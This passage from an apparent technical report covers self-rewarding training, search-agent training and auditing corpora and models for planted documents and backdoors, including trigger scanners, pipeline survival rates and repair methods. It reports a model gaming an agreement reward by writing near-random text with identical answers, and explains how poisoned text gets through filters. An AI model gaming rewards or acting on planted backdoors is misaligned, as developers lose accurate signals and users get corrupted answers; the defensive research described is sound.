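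Part of the gain in mathematics seems to come from shorter, better-presented answers. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right, but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. A model that does worse on easier problems probably has trouble finishing and presenting its answers rather than doing the mathematics. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and 71.2% were correct. Test contamination may also have helped some models, since rewards unrelated to correctness have raised scores in models that had memorised the test.

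### When agreement stops tracking the truth

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer with a similar reward. On two of their three training sets, the model matched the peak results of training with real answers. On the third, about 17,000 harder problems called DAPO, accuracy on separate tests rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree.

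He and colleagues worked out why such training can only strengthen what a model already tends to say. If the majority answer has probability *p* and training ran to its optimum for a fixed reward, the new probability would be

*p*·*k* / (*p*·*k* + 1 − *p*)

where *k* is a constant above 1 that depends on how far the training allows the model to move. In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *k*. With *k* = 2, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 57%, 73% and 84% in three rounds, whether or not it is correct. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction.

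To see this on single problems, they trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for confidence instead of using a vote. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in its first answer. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

They also compared five such rewards and found that all eventually failed, in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition. Voting failed more slowly, but even with the most stable settings the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

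The model stayed stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but not when trained on 512 or more. In one test, the majority answer was wrong for nearly all of the 32 problems, yet scores on other problems still rose. The model can hardly have learned mathematics from those answers, so this is further evidence that some of the gain comes from the form of an answer rather than its content.

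Researchers have proposed several fixes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only if it passes a strict threshold, and uses answers that are probably wrong as negative examples. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes part of its training signal from a second version of the question, so that the model can't succeed just by repeating itself. Wang and colleagues trained more cautiously on questions with a divided vote, and matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons. All three help when the vote is close or training goes wrong, but none can correct a mistake that the model makes confidently in every version of the question. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the majority answer may reflect this kind of systematic bias.

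An outside check can correct a popular wrong answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such an answer earns rewards and gains votes from round to round, and uses tools to verify answers before they count. He et al. tried a similar approach, having a model check its own solutions to a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with a little arithmetic. Checking raised accuracy from just over 60% to more than 80% in a version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions. A version without that training succeeded with only one of two wordings of the request to check.

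### Training a model to search

A model can also learn to look for answers. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to query a search engine while reasoning. The system adds the results to the model's text, and the model may then search again or answer. It earns a reward only if its final answer exactly matches the reference answer. On seven sets of questions, this improved results by an average of 41% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for a 3-billion-parameter one, compared with methods that supply search results without this training. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar method, which also needs no human examples of how to search.

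The reference answer is treated as the truth, and the web pages are only material the model can use to reach it. Jin and colleagues also exclude the retrieved text from the loss, so the model doesn't learn to predict the text of the pages. If a page describes poinsettias as deadly and the reference answer is "drooling", a model that repeats the page's claim gets no reward. Over many questions, it might learn to rely on better sources. But exact matching is crude, and a correct answer worded differently, such as "it will drool", could also get no reward.

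This protection disappears if the reference answers come from the same unchecked web. The pipeline in *Iris* (2026) builds each question for search agents by starting from the answer. It finds pages that describe the answer, follows their links and has a model write a question that requires combining several of the pages. A verification stage follows. If the pages are wrong and the verification doesn't consult independent ones, training will reward an agent for finding the same pages rather than a veterinary site. Excluding retrieved text from the loss doesn't help, because the model still trains on its own answer, which repeats the claim.

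No experiment seems to have measured how often this happens. The closest evidence is indirect. Answer keys contain errors, and popular wrong answers become more common when training rewards them. A developer could measure the effect by giving a known share of questions a false reference answer, planting a page that supports each false answer in a private search index, and testing whether the trained model relies on similar pages on other subjects.

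Live search can also make training expensive, since each query may cost money. A developer can instead use a fixed index or have a language model write simulated search results. With simulation, the developer can deliberately include misleading pages for questions with known answers, so that the model practices rejecting them. But the simulated pages contain the errors of the model that writes them, and the misleading ones may be easier to detect than real misleading pages.

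### More answers or better ones

By the earlier formula, 10,000 labels with 20% random errors are worth roughly

10,000 × (1 − 2 × 0.2)² = 3,600

checked ones. If checking a label costs more than about three times as much as collecting an unchecked one, the unchecked labels are the better buy. If the errors are patterned, no number of unchecked labels will do.

To find out which kind they have, a developer can check 300 labels at random and sort the errors by subject and source. If 60 are wrong, the error rate is about 20%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points. If those 60 errors are scattered evenly, more unchecked labels will help. If 40 of them concern batteries, the money is better spent on having someone check the labels on battery manuals. Shafayat and colleagues found that a small checked set also reliably shows when to stop training, before rewards for agreement begin to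 do harm.

The cheapest useful check depends on the task.

| Task | Cheapest useful check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle or equation | Put the answer back into the problem | A wrongly copied problem |
| Program | Run it against tests | Faults that no test covers |
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | A theorem stated wrongly |
| Exam question with a published key | Have a different model solve it once | Errors that the key and the model share |
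| Factual question | Find the claim in two independent sources | A myth that both sources believed |
| Sorting documents | Have a person read a sample from every kind | Rare cases |

Factual questions are the hardest to check with little effort. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes training a model to back its answers with word-for-word quotations, with people rating the results. A program can instantly confirm that a quotation appears on a page, and a reader can judge in seconds whether it supports the answer, but neither check establishes that the page is right. If the question is whether poinsettias are poisonous to cats, the developer still has to choose a source to trust, such as a veterinary poison centre, whose records are better evidence than many gift-shop blogs.

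## Checking the corpus and the model before release

An auditor deciding whether a corpus is fit to train on or a model is fit to release should start with the corpus, because a bad page is easy to delete before training.

### A record for every document

The auditor should first ask for the corpus's provenance records. For the hypothetical houseplant article, a useful record would look like this.

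| Entry | Example | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The page's address and the name of the crawl | Find everything else from the same site |
| Fetch time | 14 March 2026, 09:12 | Find text that appeared suddenly |
| Hashes | One for the raw page, one for the extracted text | Confirm that this is the text in the corpus |
| Filter decisions | English score 0.97, top quality tier, 39 copies removed | See why the page got in |
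| Weight | Repeated seven times | Count how often the model will see it |

If the pipeline stored each page's address, a developer who learns that the houseplant site has been serving planted text can delete all the site's pages in one pass. If it kept only the text, the developer would have to recognise the pages by their content, which the usual filters can't do.

Removing duplicates makes good records even more important. If 40 sites carry the same article and the pipeline keeps one copy, the record should list all 40 addresses. Otherwise the developer might block the original site but leave the article in the corpus under a reposter's address. If a language model has rewritten a page, the record should link to the original for the same reason.

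At 300 bytes each, records for the 3.15 billion web documents left in Dolma 3 after quality scoring would take up less than a terabyte. The auditor can test the records by drawing 200 documents, finding each one in the archived crawl and recomputing its hash. If all 200 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1.5% of the records are wrong, but this test doesn't check whether the pages' claims are true.

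### How many documents to read

The auditor could then read a random sample of the corpus. Suppose it has a billion documents and 250 of them are planted, so that the planted share, *p*, is 0.000025%. The chance of finding at least one planted document in *n* random draws is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this to 95% gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p* = 12 million

A person who read one document a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need a century to read a sample of 12 million documents. A language model could read the sample for $1,200, at a hundredth of a cent per document, but only about three of the documents would be planted. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the others, those three would be mixed in with about 120,000 false alarms.

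A clean sample is weak evidence that the corpus contains no planted text. If an auditor reads 10,000 randomly chosen documents and finds nothing planted, the planted share could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 documents in a billion. Random samples work well for finding common faults, such as leftover menus or pages in the wrong language, but auditors have to look for planted text in the places where it is likely to be.

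The first way to direct the search is by source. If all 250 planted documents are on a group of suspect sites with 100,000 documents in total, they make up 0.25% of that group, and a random sample of 1,200 documents from it has a 95% chance of including at least one. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl this way. If they had sampled at random from the same six crawls, they would have needed about 70 million pages for a 95% chance of finding one of their 564 documents.

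The auditor can also look for bursts of new pages on a subject. If a subject normally gets about ten new pages per crawl, chance alone will hardly ever push the count above 20, so someone should read the pages if there are 200. Most bursts will have an innocent cause, such as a product recall or a news story.

Unusual strings that many documents share are also worth searching for, because a backdoor with a fixed trigger depends on repetition of the same phrase. A *suffix array* makes this search practical by listing every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, which puts repeated strings next to each other. A program can then pick out strings that occur on a few hundred unrelated sites but didn't occur in last year's crawl. Most will be slogans, product names or legal notices. The search also can't find a backdoor that responds to a subject instead of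 a phrase.

### Sending marked documents through the pipeline

Even if the auditor finds nothing planted, the developer should know how much planted text would get through the pipeline. To measure this, it can add harmless text with a unique code to 2,000 archived pages, run the whole pipeline and search the output for the codes. The pages should be in the developer's own copy of the crawl, because marked text on the live web would bother readers and end up in other people's corpora.

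If 110 of the 2,000 marked documents survive, the rate and its 95% margin of error are

5.5% ± 1.96 × √(0.055 × 0.945 / 2,000) = 5.5% ± 1.0 points

Graf and colleagues measured the same rate for planted comments. The margin of error grows if the developer splits the result by kind of page. With 200 marked documents on each of ten kinds, it is about 3 percentage points per kind, which is still small enough to spot a kind that lets through far more than the others. The developer can rerun the same documents after every change to the pipeline, and should delete them before training.

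The result applies to hostile text only if the filters treat it like the harmless text. For text of the same form they mostly do, since planted and clean documents survived at similar rates in earlier tests. But survival varied greatly with a document's form, so a determined attacker could achieve a survival rate much higher than 5.5%. The test also doesn't measure how likely a crawler is to fetch the page or how the text would affect a model.

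### Training with and without a suspect source

To find out whether a source changes a model, the developer can train one model with it and another without it, replacing the missing text with similar text from elsewhere so that both models see the same number of tokens. Small models keep the cost down. The developer should train each version several times, because two runs on identical data also differ a little. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and there are three runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

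0.5 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.41 points

With so few runs, the difference has to exceed about 1.1 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The auditor should compare the models separately by language, date and topic, since an average over all questions could hide a slant that appears only in Belarusian or only on one disputed territory. But 20 languages and 50 topics make 1,000 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about 50 will look significant by chance. The auditor can ask new questions in the cases that look significant and see which differences remain.

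Some effects, such as the agent backdoors, are strong only in larger models and may not show up in small ones. If the source contains a backdoor, both versions will behave the same until someone happens to type the trigger.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

When a model gives a suspicious answer, the auditor will want to know which documents it came from. The fastest way to find them is to look for shared wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute's open models. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data and keeps the most unusual ones. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by how many words they share with the question and answer.

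OLMoTrace searches all the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array and took an average of 4.5 seconds to process answers of about 460 tokens. GPT-4o rated the retrieved documents' relevance from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50, so even the best match is often only loosely related to the answer.

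Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the answer. A sentence about poinsettias might match one blog exactly, although the model learned the claim from a thousand pages that worded it differently. Exact matching can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables and scored each method by how near the top it ranked the true source, with 100% meaning always first. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a method called HST.

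Other methods try to measure a document's influence on the model directly. They check whether a training step on the document would move the model's parameters in a direction that makes the answer more likely. OPUS uses a similar check to choose training text. But these methods have to repeat the computation for every document, and Liu and colleagues consider the standard version unworkable for trillions of tokens.

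In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trace a model's answer back to the training documents that influenced it. They train the model slightly towards the answer and, separately, slightly away from it, then check which training documents the changed models predict better or worse. They report better results than earlier methods, but describe finding the most influential data as a fundamental open problem.

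Such methods are hard to test because nobody knows the true source of most answers. *DataDignity* (2026) avoids this problem by training models on an invented encyclopaedia. Its test collection includes decoy articles that stay on the subject but leave out the fact needed for the answer, so a method can't succeed just by matching topics. On questions disguised with tricks such as role play, a trained scoring model found the right source among its top ten 13.2 points more often than the best existing method. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared methods on selecting training data, filtering toxic text and finding the source of facts. No method was best at all three, and simpler methods were often competitive.

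An auditor should therefore treat the traced documents as possible causes and test them by training a small model without them. Reading them may be just as useful. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive value of attribution methods is that they explain why some data mattered. For instance, if the traced pages are copies of one press release, the developer also learns that the duplicate filter missed them.

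### Scanning for backdoors

A scanner looks for signs of a backdoor when nobody knows the trigger. Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built one that needs only the model's files, based on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their planted examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. The scanner prompts the model with nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, using 510 different settings. The model often responds by writing out examples from its fine-tuning data.
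2. A program collects the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answers.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and raises an alarm if one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

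The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It often succeeded after recovering only part of the trigger, because that part was enough to set off the behaviour. Two earlier scanners did worse on the same models, and worse than their developers had claimed.

There were no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is a small number. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of 21% would still have a 5% chance of passing such a test, since 0.79¹³ is about 0.05. This matters when few models are bad. Suppose 1% of the models on a public site have backdoors, and the scanner catches 88% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Only

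0.0088 / (0.0088 + 0.0495) ≈ 15%

of its alarms would then be real.

Bullwinkel and colleagues inserted all their backdoors by fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a model would memorise 250 documents scattered through pretraining well enough for the scanner to find them. Memorisation isn't certain even after fine-tuning. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the scanner on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

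Their own method compares the suspect model with a clean one. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns everything except the hidden behaviour, and prompts on which the two models still differ are worth inspecting. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect, and each ranking was scored on a scale where 1 means that all the groups related to the backdoor came first. By one measure of the difference, the rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.91, while random orderings averaged 0.17 to 0.31. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would need enough prompts to include some close to it by chance, and would then have to read the top-ranked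 ones, because the method doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor.

In *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues studied the case of an auditor who knows which behaviour to worry about but has no clean model for comparison. They built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The simplest method they tested tries about 24,000 tokens one by one and ranks them by how often they produce the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. The test was generous because the researchers had put the trigger on the list. Trying every five-token sequence from the same list would mean testing about 8 × 10²¹ sequences. Three more sophisticated search methods never found a trigger.

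False alarms were a bigger problem here than in Microsoft's test. One backdoored model was supposed to label harmful messages as safe only when the trigger was present, but 97% of random tokens had the same effect. For another model, the trigger ranked 345th among the candidates. Hughes and colleagues removed most of the misleading candidates with a second measure, based on how each one affects the link between the prompt and the model's parameters. They also point out that if a model misbehaves after almost any odd token, that is a bad sign whatever the cause.

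Ordinary benchmarks mostly failed to reveal the tampering. The tampered models' average scores stayed within about 2.5% of clean models' scores, although scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed by up to 10%. An auditor would need a clean model trained in the same way to notice that difference, which a developer may have but a customer usually won't.

Triggers that depend on meaning, such as the current year, are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues report on the Alignment Forum that they could reconstruct such triggers in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they knew what the backdoor made the model do. For now, a clean scan is a poor reason to trust a model whose training data nobody has examined. An alarm is still a good reason to hold a release and investigate.

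### Repairing a model

Rejecting a corpus costs only a new round of filtering. Repairing a trained model usually costs more and works less reliably.

Further training on clean data is the repair that takes the fewest resources. Earlier experiments found that it works quickly if the developer knows the planted behaviour and can train against it, but much less predictably otherwise. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training against attacks made the backdoors harder to detect. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a variant that disturbs the model's internal activity during training and removed backdoors better, without knowledge of the trigger.

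Developers can also try to remove the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, one of the main components of a language model, hoping that backdoors occupy a smaller part of the network than general abilities do. The success rate of backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their MMLU score. Backdoors that made answers negative were harder to remove. After the researchers removed 90% of a model with one of these backdoors, its MMLU score was no better than guessing, but the backdoor worked more often than before.

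Removing more specific parts of the model may work better. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoors that switch a model from English to French or German. It broke the model's internal activity down into separate features, and removing some of these suppressed the switch. But features that reliably detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so a developer who removes a detector could leave the backdoor working.

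*Unlearning* tries to remove what a model learned from particular documents without training it again from scratch. A simple version trains the model to give those documents a lower probability. The developer needs a list of the documents, which is another reason to keep records, and has to know when to stop. Suppose 1,000 pages discuss poinsettias, 700 call them deadly, and 300 of those 700 are planted. Without the planted pages, 400 of the remaining 700 would call them deadly, so the probability the model gives that claim should fall from 70% to 57%. If the developer keeps lowering the probability of the planted sentences, it will fall well below 57%, and the model will lose what it learned from honest pages too. In this case the result would be closer to the truth, but with a true claim it would be further away. The result should be compared with a model trained without the planted pages,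 but unlearning is meant to avoid training that model. Developers can at least test an unlearning method on small models, where they can afford to train both versions.

Retraining without the bad documents is the surest repair, provided that the developer has found them all. Going back to a saved copy of the model from before it saw the first planted page rarely helps. If 250 planted documents are at random positions in the training data, the first one comes up on average after

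1/251 ≈ 0.4%

of training, so the developer would have to repeat nearly everything. If the planted text was only in the last tenth of pretraining, they could keep the first nine tenths, and if it was only in the post-training data, they could keep the whole pretrained model. The records of what the model saw and when determine which of these is possible.

### What officials ask for and what developers publish

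In May 2025, the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security*, guidance on securing the data used to train and operate AI systems, with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, the guidance covers three risks (the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and gradual drift in the data) and sets out ten steps, beginning with a check that sources are reliable and accurate. CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) lists digital signatures, provenance tracking and trusted infrastructure among the main recommendations. A digital signature lets a developer confirm who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since.

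CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) provides advisory guidance for defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It suits a power company that trains a model on its own sensor readings better than a developer who trains on a web crawl. Signatures and provenance records work for both once the data has been collected. But nobody can check every site in a web crawl for accuracy, and hardly any site owners sign their pages.

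The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since 2 August 2025, partly to show what copyrighted material they used (CADE Project, *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*). The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the official template a "common minimal baseline". A summary can show outsiders what kinds of data went into a model, which helps with questions about slant or missing sources, but finding 250 planted documents requires a record for each document.

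A few developers publish far more. The Allen Institute for AI releases the full training data of its OLMo models, which allowed outsiders to find the leaked logic puzzles. Liu and colleagues note that their tracing system would work for any model whose provider has the complete training data. A company that keeps its corpus secret could therefore run the system internally, or let an outside auditor use it without handing over the data.

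Whoever does the audit has to turn its results into decisions, and most findings have an innocent explanation that is worth ruling out first.

| Finding | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Many documents have no address or hash | The pipeline discarded its records | Rebuild the corpus from the raw crawl |
| An odd phrase suddenly appears on hundreds of sites | An advertising campaign or planted text | Read the pages, then block the source if necessary |
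| More marked documents survive than last time | A change to the extractor or a filter | Test each stage separately |
| Answers differ between languages | A slant in one language's pages | Train small models with and without the suspect source |
| Scores are much lower on new test questions | Test contamination or harder questions | Search all training data for the old questions |
| Errors rise on recent documents | Distribution shift | Label a few hundred recent examples |
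| A scanner reports a trigger | A backdoor or a generally fragile model | Hold the release and try random strings for comparison |
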